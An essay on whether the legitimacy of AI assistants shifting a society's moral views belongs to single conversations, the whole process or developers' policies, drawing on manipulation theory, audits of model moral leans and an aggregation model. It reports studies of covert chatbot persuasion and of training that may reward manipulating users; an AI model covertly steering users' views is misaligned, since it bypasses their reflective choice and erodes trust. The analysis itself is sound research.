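# Whether legitimacy belongs to single persuasive acts or to whole social processes

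## The question and the two levels of judgement

People who write about the ethics of persuasion usually ask whether one person influenced another fairly, for example without lying or playing on a weakness. Conversational AI raises the same question on a larger scale, because a single assistant can talk with much of a country's population and answer a moral question in much the same way each time. If a society's moral views change as a result, it is unclear whether legitimacy is required of each conversation, the change as a whole, or the decision to build an assistant that answers that way.

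In an invented case, a country's ten million adults are evenly split on whether grown children owe their ageing parents care at home. Many of them ask the same popular assistant. Its answers are true, give the arguments on both sides and hide nothing. But they have a lean, a consistent tilt in how the assistant treats a contested moral question, in this case slightly towards "no such duty". Perhaps they tend to mention a daughter's lost career before a father's loneliness. Years later, a clear majority holds that there is no such duty. Researchers read through the conversations and cannot point to a bad one. Suppose too that without the lean, opinion would have stayed near an even split. Does anyone have grounds for complaint?

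Assistants of roughly this kind exist. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) put 55 requests for advice to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, first on their own and then with a line placing the user in each of twelve countries in turn. Of the 715 answers, 61.4% presented several views and leaned towards one. Another 29.8% simply recommended a position, and only 5.3% gave competing views equal weight. Pourdavood chose topics on which countries disagree most. Another copy of Claude classified the answers, though a human coder agreed with it on 39 of a sample of 40.

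Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, came closer to the invented question. One of the ten dilemmas in that audit concerns an eldest child with a job offer abroad and ageing parents who need support. Across 840 answers, assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google averaged 0.76 points more individualist, on a five-point scale, than survey answers from the user's own country. The eldest child's dilemma was among the eight that showed this lean. However, the benchmark for that dilemma was a survey item on obedience, which is a loose proxy for views about care, and other AI models did the scoring. The two audits also disagree about the effect of naming the user's country. Pourdavood found that it barely changed the substance of the advice, while Jeripity Venkata found that it made the advice noticeably less individualist. This matters here because a lean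 that adapts to each audience pushes a society less uniformly than one that does not. Neither audit measured whether any user's views changed.

Large shifts on this question also happen without any assistant. The Asia Business Daily's *Who Should Care for Aging Parents?* reports that 52.6% of South Koreans in a national panel survey agreed in 2007 that children should support their parents. The survey asks about support in general, not care at home. Opponents first outnumbered supporters in 2013, and agreement had fallen to about 20% by the 2022 round, before chat assistants could have played much part. In 2025 it was 20.63%. In the same newspaper's *Only 20% Agree 'Children Should Support Parents'*, experts attribute the fall to low birth rates, an ageing population and unstable work. So the new majority in the invented country is not by itself a sign that anything went wrong, and any complaint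 has to concern how that majority came about.

### What legitimate influence means

Influencing people is not wrong in itself. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* illustrates this with a politician who wants votes: winning people over is what democracy is for, and what matters is how the politician does it. Influence on someone's views is therefore legitimate when neither that person nor their society has a justified complaint about how it happened. The definition includes both because the dispute is partly about whether a society can have a complaint that none of its members has.

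Legitimacy in this sense is separate from truth. A man whose belief in the duty was planted by a hypnotist has a complaint even if the duty is real, while a woman who gives up the belief after a long and honest argument with her sister has none, even if she is now mistaken. The invented case can therefore be judged without settling what children owe their parents. Someone who agrees with the new majority can still object to how it formed, and someone who disagrees may have to admit that it formed fairly. A good procedure may be legitimate partly because it tends to correct errors, but that tendency does not depend on which answer is correct this time.

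The old even split has no special standing either. The 2023 workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that human values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones. If the country's people would otherwise have reasoned their way to a new view, an assistant that kept them at fifty-fifty could also give them grounds for complaint.

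Political philosophers mostly use "legitimacy" differently, to mean a government's right to make and enforce rules. The assistant in the case commands nobody, and a user who disagrees with it faces no penalty. Both uses concern how something came about, so a fairly elected government can be legitimate and still govern badly. The two may also overlap in practice, if enough influence over a population amounts to power over it. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, Benn and Lazar (2021) conclude that the real problem with AI systems that target people and shape their behaviour is a crisis of legitimacy, and their concern is who ends up holding power and knowledge.

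### Interactions and structures

The philosophers Benn and Lazar also distinguish two ways of criticising a social practice, and the rest of the argument depends on this distinction. An interactional critique concerns harm that the dealings between agents that make up the practice directly cause to individuals. It rests on what they call self-authenticating claims, facts about a person that are enough on their own to give other people duties towards her. In their example, the claims of enslaved people bound others whether or not a majority supported the abolitionists.

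A structural critique examines the combined effects of people's dealings with one another. Benn and Lazar define social structures as the products of human interaction, intended or not, that reliably steer a society towards certain outcomes, and they concentrate on institutions and incentives. Their structural critique covers the distribution of power, knowledge and resources, as well as aggregate effects, which are small for each person but large for a society. In a footnote, they add that if a practice gives rise to a structure that then damages individuals' claims, the critique is still structural because the structure causes the damage.

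They concede that nobody has an individual claim to one cumulative outcome over another. People must decide together which outcome they want, and winning others' support is part of what gives a structural cause its value. In the invented country, a citizen who dislikes the new majority therefore cannot claim that she was entitled to a society that stayed evenly divided. She can argue that the society should have had some say over whether one assistant tilted it, but then she has to win over her fellow citizens, many of whom the assistant has already persuaded that the result is fine.

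Benn and Lazar were writing about advertising, feeds and recommendation systems that collect personal data and target messages at people. They argue that such systems can manipulate a group while barely manipulating its members. That distinction also applies to the assistant in this case, but their conclusion about those systems may not, because the assistant collects no personal data and targets no one.

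Two kinds of test follow from the distinction. An interaction-level test judges one exchange between a persuader and a listener, using only facts about that exchange, such as whether the statements were true or whether the listener could push back. A process-level test judges how views changed across a whole society over time. It may use facts that can't be found in any single exchange, such as how many people took advice from the same source and whether that source consistently leaned one way.

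These tests differ in the facts they use, which is not quite how Benn and Lazar draw their distinction. Suppose a user learns that the assistant gave the same tilted answer to millions of others, and says she would have weighed its advice differently had she known. Her complaint looks interactional because it is an individual one, but a transcript of her conversation would not support it, since the transcript doesn't show what the assistant told other users. An interaction-level test would therefore miss her complaint, while a process-level standard could consider it.

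### Four positions

Defenders of the acts-only position hold that a shift in a society's views is legitimate if every exchange behind it was. They say that views belong to people, and that a society has no separate mind that anyone could wrong. Each person who gave up the duty heard true things, weighed them and can now give her reasons. Defenders argue that calling the overall shift illegitimate means telling her that her reasons stopped counting because too many others found them convincing. Common usage supports their position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* distinguishes manipulation from both rational persuasion and coercion. Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, notes that writers often treat rational persuasion as morally innocuous, although he thinks it can be wrongful and that online settings make this more likely.

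The acts-only position can be strict. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, rules out deception by selective emphasis and asks the assistant to be wary of promoting its own views. A test that strict might detect the lean within a single conversation, and then an acts-only defender could condemn the shift as well. But the defender cannot judge every conversation legitimate and still condemn the result. This limit rests on the preservation principle, the claim that whatever arises from a legitimate starting point by legitimate steps is itself legitimate.

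Defenders of the process-only position argue that any large change in moral opinion involves some lies and some bullying, so if one bad exchange made the outcome illegitimate, hardly any society could have changed its mind legitimately. They judge the course of the change as a whole, perhaps by whether people went on hearing from those who disagreed, or whether the society could have noticed a mistake and reversed it. They compare it to an election, where a canvasser's lie to one voter does not void the count. They would reserve judgement on the invented case, since it leaves out most of what they need to know. One difficulty for this position is that the canvasser wronged the voter, and a standard that applies only to the whole society does not address that wrong. Its defenders can answer that her complaint is sound, but that it is against the canvasser and does not invalidate the election.

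Another view requires both the individual exchanges and the overall process to be legitimate. Honest exchanges protect each listener, and a sound process protects a society's ability to reconsider. If either fails, someone has a complaint that the other's success does not answer. Benn and Lazar come closest to this view, since they object to an exclusively interactional approach but still treat individuals' claims as real. Read literally, the requirement is too strict, because one dishonest conversation in ten million would make a whole shift in national opinion illegitimate. Its defenders could set a threshold, though it is hard to see how they would justify a particular number. They could instead ask whether the shift depended on the dishonest conversations, which seems better but concedes a good deal to the view that only the process matters.

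According to the developer-policy position, the act that matters is a company's adoption of a deployment policy, meaning how its assistant is disposed to answer across all its conversations. The position rejects the choice between judging conversations and judging the process because both sides have overlooked this act. Adopting the policy was a single act that reached ten million people. The nearest human parallel is perhaps someone who writes the only textbook that every school in a country uses. Nobody would assess that writer's slant by asking whether any one pupil's reading of a chapter went badly.

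Much of the reasoning behind the developer-policy position comes from Anthropic itself. Anthropic describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because so many different people send it messages, and recommends imagining a thousand users sending the same request. Its example is a question about household chemicals, which a few of those users might ask with harmful intent. In a separate passage on honesty, Anthropic warns that an assistant nudging people towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same. The developer-policy position combines these passages by applying the thousand-user exercise to a moral lean, where no user means harm and the concern is the combined effect on all of them.

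Developers do make choices at this level. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic, in *Claude's new constitution*, calls its constitution the final authority on how Claude should behave. But a written framework is not the same as a lean, and Pourdavood could not tell how much of the tilt in Claude's advice came from the constitution and how much from training data or other parts of the process. If nobody chose the lean, defenders of this position have to say that a developer is responsible for dispositions it failed to notice, or at least for those it could have measured. They also need a developer to hold responsible. When millions of unconnected speakers happen to lean the same way, there is no policy to judge, though a process-level standard would still apply.

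### Good and bad acts, good and bad processes

The exchanges and the process can each be sound or unsound, which gives four combinations. The examples below all use the same country and the same question.

| Exchanges | Process | Example | Who accepts the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Families, clergy, nurses and several rival assistants argue honestly and in the open, and most people come to reject the duty. | Defenders of acts-only, process-only and both-must-pass |
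| Good | Bad | One honest assistant with a slight lean becomes nearly everyone's adviser, and other voices fade. | Defenders of acts-only |
| Bad | Good | Campaigners on both sides lie about nursing homes, the press exposes them, and opinion settles on other grounds. | Defenders of process-only |
| Bad | Bad | A company has its assistant cite invented studies, and rival sources of advice disappear. | None of the three |

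The developer-policy position does not match the rows, because its defenders first ask who set the disposition. The lying campaigners have no deployment policy, while the company with the invented studies has one that almost anyone would condemn. In the top row, each rival developer is responsible for its own assistant, and any one assistant's lean matters less because there are others.

Most of the disagreement is over the second row. The invented case belongs there if its process was bad. Acts-only defenders deny that it could have been, because every exchange was in order. They say "bad process" is then only a name for a result that somebody dislikes. Their opponents have to identify a fault in the process without relying on a fault in the conversations. The number of cases in that row depends on how strict the tests for a single conversation are. A strict enough test would class the exchanges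 with the slightly leaning assistant as bad instead.

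## Tests for a single conversation

The assistant in the invented country tells no lies and threatens nobody, so a critic of a single conversation will probably have to show that the assistant manipulated the user. Manipulation, broadly, is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's capacity to decide for reasons. Philosophers have defined it more precisely in several ways, and a slight lean does better on some of their tests than on others.

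No official definition settles the matter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, notes that experts often contrast manipulation with rational persuasion. Manipulation in this sense means steering someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Rational persuasion relies on honest argument, so that people authentically endorse what they come to believe. But the report calls the distinction contentious in practice, because researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Developers who want to monitor an assistant for manipulative answers must therefore first decide what to look for, and measures against manipulation are likely to restrict some useful teaching and emotional support as well.

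All the tests can be applied to one example conversation. A woman whose father can no longer cook for himself asks the assistant whether she owes him a place in her home. The assistant describes what she might lose at work, then how lonely he might be, and gives arguments for and against a duty to take him in. Everything it says is true. Afterwards, she is a little less sure that she owes him this.

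### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by finding and exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The weakness may be one that most people share, such as a tendency to be swayed by how a choice is framed, or a private fear. An influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison, since people usually know when someone is arguing with them or threatening them.

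Their example of a psychiatrist's advertisement shows that the test needs facts about what the advertiser intended and whom it targeted. A banner with the doctor's contact details, shown to everyone who visits a health website, is unlikely to manipulate anyone. A banner with the same words does manipulate people if the advertiser shows it only to those who seem depressed, at the hours when they are thought to feel worst.

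The woman can see every argument in the assistant's answer and which came first, but she can't easily see that the assistant nearly always puts them in that order. People often miss this kind of bias. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues summarise, 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions, and fewer than 30% of them detected the bias. So the bias in the assistant's ordering may well be hidden from her, and if she gives too much weight to whatever she reads first, it also influences her through a weakness. But the conversation passes, because the developer didn't intend this and the assistant didn't target her for that weakness. It would fail if the developer had noticed that the order swayed people and had kept it for that reason.

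Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation harms people by interfering with how they decide. On their view, secretly steering a person harms her even if it moves her towards her own goals, because she ends up not understanding why she acted. A hidden push towards the right answer about ageing parents would therefore still harm the people pushed.

The account has trouble with open manipulation. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill in which a father keeps telling his adult daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. She cancels the trip out of guilt. He hides nothing, yet most people would say that he manipulated her. Susser and colleagues suspect that people like the father are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. They argue that once the target knows about an influence, she can take it into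 account like any other.

Klenk objects that if manipulation must be successfully hidden, whether a salesman manipulates would depend on how alert his customer is. People would also be tempted to fight manipulation by training the public to notice it, which leaves the manipulators alone. Counting attempts at concealment as manipulation would avoid these problems, and Susser and colleagues do call the attempt central, although they say that a manipulator succeeds only when the target is unaware. In the invented country, a remedy based on awareness would mean teaching ten million adults to detect a lean that trained researchers could not find in any single conversation.

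### Falling short of an ideal

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulating someone means trying to make that person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention also falls short of its ideal when someone dwells too much on something that matters less to the choice. Iago manipulates Othello in all of these ways without limiting what Othello can do.

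The assistant comes closer to failing this test under the ideal for attention. The woman has acquired no false belief, and if she feels less guilty, that may or may not suit her situation. But the answer drew her attention to her career before her father's loneliness, and she may have gone on thinking mostly about her career. A critic can't say she thought about it too much without knowing how much a career matters compared with a lonely parent, which is more or less the question she asked.

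Philosophers who accept this general approach disagree about whose standard applies. Noggle's 1996 version uses the influencer's own standard. A developer who sincerely thinks that careers deserve more weight is therefore not manipulating anyone by having the assistant mention them first, and the conversation passes the test. Others apply an objective standard, which depends on what really matters most. People who believe that children have a duty to their parents would then find manipulation where people who reject that duty find good advice. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge the influence without first settling what children owe their parents.

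According to the encyclopedia, true statements might manipulate through selection. A nutrition label, for example, may lead shoppers to choose by health when they would otherwise have chosen by taste. One defence is that some selection is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a crowded train who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Some bumping was bound to happen, but that doesn't excuse this bump. The assistant also has to mention something first, though it could vary what that is. But the woman's transcript would look the same whether the order came from a fixed habit or a coin toss.

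Nagging and peer pressure are a problem for Noggle's original account, because they can work without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In his 2025 revision, the Mistake Account, manipulation is influence that works by inducing a mistake, and giving in against one's better judgement counts as a mistake. The revision makes little difference to the woman's case, because nobody pressured her.

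Unintended influence is a more serious difficulty for a test of the assistant. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, describes software that tests several versions of a website and automatically keeps the one that sells most. That version may trap customers even though the owner never meant to mislead anyone. An assistant that picked up a slant in training could likewise influence users in ways nobody intended. One response is to say that manipulation requires intent, so neither case qualifies. Another, close to Klenk's own view, is to hold designers responsible for not taking enough care.

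### Carelessness about reasons

Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues that what all manipulators share is carelessness. On Klenk's definition, one person aims to manipulate another if and only if two things hold:

- The influencer aims for the other person to do, think or feel something, by means of some method.
- The influencer disregards whether that method reveals to the other person any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

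A manipulator would have used the method even if it had revealed no reasons. Someone can care whether the reasons exist and still manipulate, as when a parent knows that a child has good reason to go to bed but uses whatever trick works. Reminders from a meditation app are manipulative if the designers wanted people to keep opening the app and would have sent anything that achieved this, but not if they wanted to show users why a quiet minute might help.

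This definition easily handles the case of the guilt-tripping father, and it can also cover machines without requiring us to decide whether they have intentions. In 2024 Klenk, who by then preferred the word "indifference", proposed looking at the function of a means of influence. If a recommender system suggests a video because the suggestion holds people's attention, and not because it helps them see reasons, then the suggestion is manipulative regardless of anyone's intentions.

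Whether the woman's conversation passes depends on where the lean came from. Developers commonly train assistants on human feedback. People compare or rate answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Bengio and colleagues warn that this method may reward models for manipulating users. Suppose the raters, mostly people of working age, preferred answers that put the career first because they enjoyed reading them. Training would have kept that order as long as the ratings stayed high, even if it had helped nobody to think. The answer contains reasons, but only because the raters happened to like them. This is indifference in Klenk's sense, so the conversation appears to fail if the lean arose this way.

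A defender has two replies. The first is that raters may prefer an answer because it helps them think, in which case training for approval also indirectly selects for reasons. How far this holds is an empirical question, and Klenk is doubtful because people have a questionable record of spotting manipulation. The second reply relies on the first half of the definition, since training aimed at approval and not at making anyone doubt a duty to parents. Strictly, then, the assistant may have manipulated the woman into being pleased with its answer while changing her moral view only as a side effect, and Klenk excludes purely accidental influence. This second reply is technically sound but not very comforting, because the same careless process produced both results.

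A different assistant, trained to say whatever would best help each user see the reasons that bear on her choice, might have given the woman the same answer word for word and passed. A reader couldn't tell the two assistants apart from the transcript alone. Klenk suggests a check that might help. Evaluators would work out what a system trying to reveal reasons to this particular user would have said, and treat any difference from the actual answer as a sign of indifference. Such a system might have asked what her father wants, or whether she has a brother who could help. Evaluators would still have to judge which reasons were worth raising, but that is easier to agree on than how much weight each one deserves.

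Critics say that the definition counts too much as manipulation, since few sellers choose their methods to reveal reasons to buyers. Klenk accepts this, because he does not think manipulation is wrong by definition and suspects that it is often permissible, as when parents deal with small children. He also concedes that generative AI might be manipulative in everything it does, which would make the test useless for telling good assistants from bad ones. If the assistant fails the test, the woman therefore has a reason to ask how the developer trained it, but perhaps not yet grounds for complaint.

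### Respect for reflective choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that any single definition covers all manipulation. His 2025 book, *Manipulation*, offers two accounts, neither of which he treats as exhaustive. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he describes manipulation as trickery that doesn't respect people as capable of making a reflective choice. As an example, he tells his interviewer that he has two children and two dogs, and how sad he will be if people dislike his book. His 2016 definition made manipulation a matter of degree, depending on how far an influence fails to engage a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate.

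Applying this test requires knowing how the influence addressed the listener and whether it left her able to think the matter through. One of the eight test cases that open Sunstein's book is a property company that presents its prices so that tenants look only at the monthly rent and overlook high charges for water, electricity and repairs. Both the company and the assistant rely on emphasis, but the company wants tenants to overlook the charges, whereas the assistant tells the woman about her father's loneliness in the next paragraph. She has what she needs to disagree, so the conversation passes this test more comfortably than Klenk's.

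In the chapter *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein gives two objections to manipulation. The Kantian objection is that it takes away people's agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist objection, which concerns how well people's lives go, is that it replaces the choices of people who probably know their own situation best with those of outsiders who probably lack important information. The Kantian objection gives the woman little to complain about, since the assistant offered her arguments and left the decision to her. The welfarist objection gives her more, because the assistant leans the same way for millions of people whose fathers it knows almost nothing about. Still, the assistant only advises, and she knows more than it does only about some parts of the question. She knows best whether she could live with her father, but she may know no better than anyone else what children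 in general owe their parents.

Some ordinary cases count against the account. A passenger who yells a warning doesn't engage the driver's powers of deliberation, but isn't manipulating the driver. Klenk argues more generally that people often have good reason to think or act without reflecting. He adds that one can't say how much engagement is sufficient without already having a theory of which influences are appropriate. Sunstein's own example is also a slightly odd case of trickery, because the appeal to guilt is so obvious.

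### What the tests leave out

Suppose the woman's conversation stays the same while the country around it changes. She might be the assistant's only user or one of six million. She might have no other adviser, or she might also talk to a sister, a priest and three rival assistants that lean the other way. The leans of all the country's assistants might cancel out or together produce a new majority. These differences could determine whether the country's views have shifted for worrying reasons, but applying any of the four accounts to her conversation would give much the same result in each case.

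These accounts depend partly on facts outside the single conversation. Other advisers would make it easier for her to discover the assistant's lean, which matters if manipulation has to be hidden. Bengio and colleagues also point out that exposure to competing viewpoints could limit the effect of any one source. Klenk's test depends on how the developer trained the assistant, which is a fact about all its conversations. But the accounts use these wider facts only as evidence of how one party treated another, and none of them covers what happens to people's opinions in aggregate.

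This is not a flaw in the definitions of manipulation, which are meant to judge what an influencer does to a target. But it is a problem for an acts-only defender who concludes that, because nobody manipulated anybody, nobody has a complaint. She could respond with a stricter test that forbids favoring one side of a contested moral question, even slightly. But few people would object if the woman's aunt said the same true things in the same order, with the same slight preference. If it is wrong for the assistant to say these things but not for the aunt, something other than the words must explain the difference.

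A test for a single conversation can't depend on how many people are listening, but it can depend on the relationship between the speakers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Patricia Greenspan's suggestion that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of that relationship, and that these terms vary. Users may expect balance from an assistant that presents itself as impartial, while nobody expects it from an aunt. Someone who judges only single acts can therefore criticise the assistant's lean without mentioning scale. But this criticism would no longer apply if the assistant announced its lean, because users would stop expecting balance, and the country's opinion might still shift just as far.

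### Disclosure and consent

An obvious fix is to tell each user how many people get similar answers, as well as which way the assistant leans. In the interview with the American Academy of Sciences and Letters, Sunstein suggests that disclosure and social norms may sometimes be a better answer than law to algorithms that exploit people's weaknesses, though he doesn't rule out law. A notice could state that the assistant tends to put the case against the duty first and has given six million people in the country much the same answer. The woman could then ask it to argue the other side, or look for someone who hasn't consulted it. She could no longer complain that nobody had told her about the scale.

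Notices often do less than this. Susser and colleagues argue that telling people they are the target of manipulation doesn't neutralise it, because they would also need to understand who is doing it, how and why. According to Bengio and colleagues, labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation. Such labels identify the source but not any lean, so a more specific notice might work better. But even a perfect notice would inform people one at a time. A user who heeds it corrects one opinion in ten million, and if most people read it and carry on as before, the total effect on opinion hardly changes.

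Consent has a similar limit. Klenk leaves open whether someone can make manipulation permissible by agreeing to it, for example by choosing a health assistant that uses manipulative tactics to get her to exercise. If she can, she gives up only her own complaint. A patient can give fully informed consent to antibiotics, knowing that heavy use breeds resistant bacteria. Her consent allows the doctor to treat her, but it doesn't settle how freely the country should prescribe antibiotics, because people who never took them will catch the resistant infections too.

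In the invented country, those people include an old man who has never used the assistant. His children, his neighbours and the politicians who decide what home care to fund have gradually come to think that nobody owes him a place in a family home. He has no right to his neighbours' agreement, but he may be objecting to how their opinion formed. Their consent to their own conversations doesn't answer that objection, because he took part in none of them.

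Even if every adult used the assistant and agreed to its terms, their agreement might be partly a product of the assistant. Klenk imagines an AI system that persuades its users that hidden influence is a legitimate form of persuasion, and argues that designers should not simply adopt the users' new opinion. Agreement can also hide what people want as a group. Sunstein describes research in which students wanted perhaps $50 or $100 to give up social media for a month, but said they would pay to give it up if everyone else in their group did so too. Fear of being left out explains much of this, and an assistant may not cause the same fear. Even so, the woman could sensibly keep asking it for advice while wishing that the rest of the country relied on it less, and a consent form would not let her express that wish.

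## How small shifts in opinion add up

The woman who asked about her father was only slightly less sure afterward that she owed him a place in her home. To turn an even split in public opinion into a clear majority, the assistant would have to have the same small effect on people across much of the country, and the effect would have to last.

At this scale, random differences between conversations hardly matter. Suppose the assistant tossed a coin each time to decide whether to mention the career or the loneliness first. Over six million conversations, one order would typically outnumber the other by about 2,400, or 0.04% of the total. A fixed habit does not average out, because it pushes all six million conversations in the same direction, and so it could shift opinion across the country.

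### One lean over many years

Researchers often measure persuasion in standard deviations (SD), where one SD is roughly how far a typical person's opinion lies from the average. In that unit, a simple formula gives the shift in a society's average opinion after t years:

shift = a × e × b × (1 − r^t) / (1 − r)

- a is the share of the population that assistants reach on this question each year.
- e is the effect of a year's contact on each person reached, in SD.
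- b is the net lean. It is 1 if everyone meets the same lean at full strength, and 0 if opposite leans cancel out.
- r is the fraction of a shift that remains one year later.

In the first year, opinion moves by a × e × b. By the end of the second year, a fraction r of that shift remains, and the assistant has added another a × e × b. After t years, the total shift is a × e × b × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(t−1)), which equals a × e × b × (1 − r^t)/(1 − r). If r is below 1, the shift levels off at a × e × b/(1 − r), because people then lose as much of the effect each year as the assistant adds.

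Suppose the assistant reaches half the population each year (a = 0.5), moves each of them by 0.03 SD and always leans the same way (b = 1). Each year then adds 0.015 SD. If people keep half of any shift from one year to the next, the total levels off at 0.03 SD and is almost there by the fourth year. If they keep nine tenths, it levels off at 0.15 SD but takes longer, reaching about 0.06 SD after five years and 0.10 SD after ten.

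If opinions follow a bell curve and everyone on one side of the midpoint accepts the duty, a shift of 0.03 SD on an evenly split question moves about 1 person in 100 across the midpoint, and a shift of 0.15 SD moves about 6. In a country of ten million adults, that is roughly 120,000 and 600,000 people. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 has the same final effect as making every conversation five times as persuasive, so how long people keep a new view matters at least as much as how strongly the assistant pushes it.

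The formula treats each year's push as equally effective, however many came before. Its estimate could be too low if users come to trust the assistant more. *Tailored to you* (2026), which followed people over repeated sessions with a chatbot, found that they rated it as more competent and felt closer to it over time. The estimate could be too high if people stop responding to arguments they have already heard. The formula also leaves out influence that people pass on to one another, which could make the total larger.

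### When leans cancel

In a country with several assistants, some might lean towards the duty and others against it. Let σ be the typical size of one vendor's lean from a balanced answer, and suppose that nobody knows in advance which way it will go. Let ρ be the correlation between two vendors' leans, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If each person uses one assistant, the net lean is the average of the vendors' leans, weighted by their market shares s.

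The variance of that average has two parts. Each vendor contributes s²σ² on its own, and these contributions add up to Hσ², where H is the sum of the squared market shares. The pairs of vendors together contribute ρ(1 − H)σ². Adding the parts and taking the square root gives:

typical net lean = σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)

With a single vendor, H is 1 and no other vendor's lean offsets its own. H falls to 0.1 with ten equal vendors. The table gives the typical net lean for several markets as a multiple of σ.

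| Market | H | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One vendor with 60%, four with 10% each | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Ten equal vendors | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| A hundred equal vendors | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Competition removes only the part of the lean that vendors don't share. However many vendors there are, the typical net lean can't fall below σ√ρ, which is half of σ when the correlation ρ is 0.25. If a regulator split the invented assistant into ten equal companies with unrelated leans, the net lean would typically fall by about two thirds, and the 6-point shift in the example above would become about 2 points. If ρ were 0.8, the net lean would typically fall by less than a tenth, leaving a shift of more than 5 points.

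People's views can move even when the net lean is zero. If half the country uses an assistant that favours the duty and the other half uses one that rejects it, the average may stay the same while the two halves grow apart. Leans can also cancel within one person who consults several advisers. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral advice from robots to people making military decisions, the advice shifted choices temporarily, but people often moved back towards their first preference when they heard something different. Someone who asks three assistants about her father may end up close to where she started if the assistants disagree.

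### How similar the models' moral answers are

Models from different companies often give very similar moral advice. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and had ten models, five American and five Chinese, choose between actions that each expressed one of ten values, such as security or benevolence. The researchers compared how often each model chose each value and found a correlation between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models. For pairs of the 47 Americans whose answers they kept, the correlation ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

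That is not yet evidence for a ρ of 0.99. The average human profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the average model profile, so the models may resemble one another largely because each resembles the average person. ρ depends on whether the models depart from balance in the same direction on the same question. Two models could put equal weight on benevolence across 3,000 dilemmas and still lean in opposite directions on a question about ageing parents.

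Averaging can also create agreement that isn't there in the individual answers. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) averaged models' choices over different levels of severity and orders of presentation. Four of the five models then seemed to hold a consistent and broadly similar moral ranking, but that ranking matched none of their choices before averaging. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models from nine providers all ranked sanctity lowest of five moral concerns, and eight ranked authority highest. The same caution applies to these rankings because they also summarise many choices, more than a thousand per model.

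Studies of individual verdicts give a more mixed picture. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), pairs of leading models gave the same moral label in 91.2% of cases, compared with 88.1% for human annotators, which is not a large difference. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios, and all five agreed on 79 of them. On the other 21, agreement was close to chance, but this is partly because Madur selected those scenarios for disagreement. The reported average implies that in about 15 of the 21, a single model differed from the other four. Still, models might well split on whether children must care for their parents at home, and ρ could be much lower there than on easy cases.

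Comparing models with the public comes closer to measuring a shared lean. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models gave more weight than the average American adult to the moral concerns that liberals emphasise, and less to those that conservatives emphasise. Models also differed systematically by provider, and larger, more capable models differed more from the public. The study used a small set of questions and responses, but its result fits Jeripity Venkata's audit, in which assistants from three companies, taken together, gave more individualist advice than users' compatriots would. Both results suggest that models share a lean, with some variation between companies.

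Some common lean is likely because, according to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), developers draw on overlapping web text, train their models to predict the next word and then refine them in similar ways. But there may be no single correct figure for ρ. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement depend on which models and questions researchers include and on what they count as independence, and that the excess can almost disappear under different choices. So a ρ of 0.8 on contested moral questions is unproven, though a ρ of 0 seems unlikely. With ten equal vendors, even a ρ of 0.3 would leave 0.61σ, so competition alone probably wouldn't remove most of the lean.

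### How far conversations move people

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most realistic test so far of a chatbot's influence, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot platform and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It used only a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about basic income.

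Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. When the researchers recast one survey question as a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shift was 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 point for stealth persuasion, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

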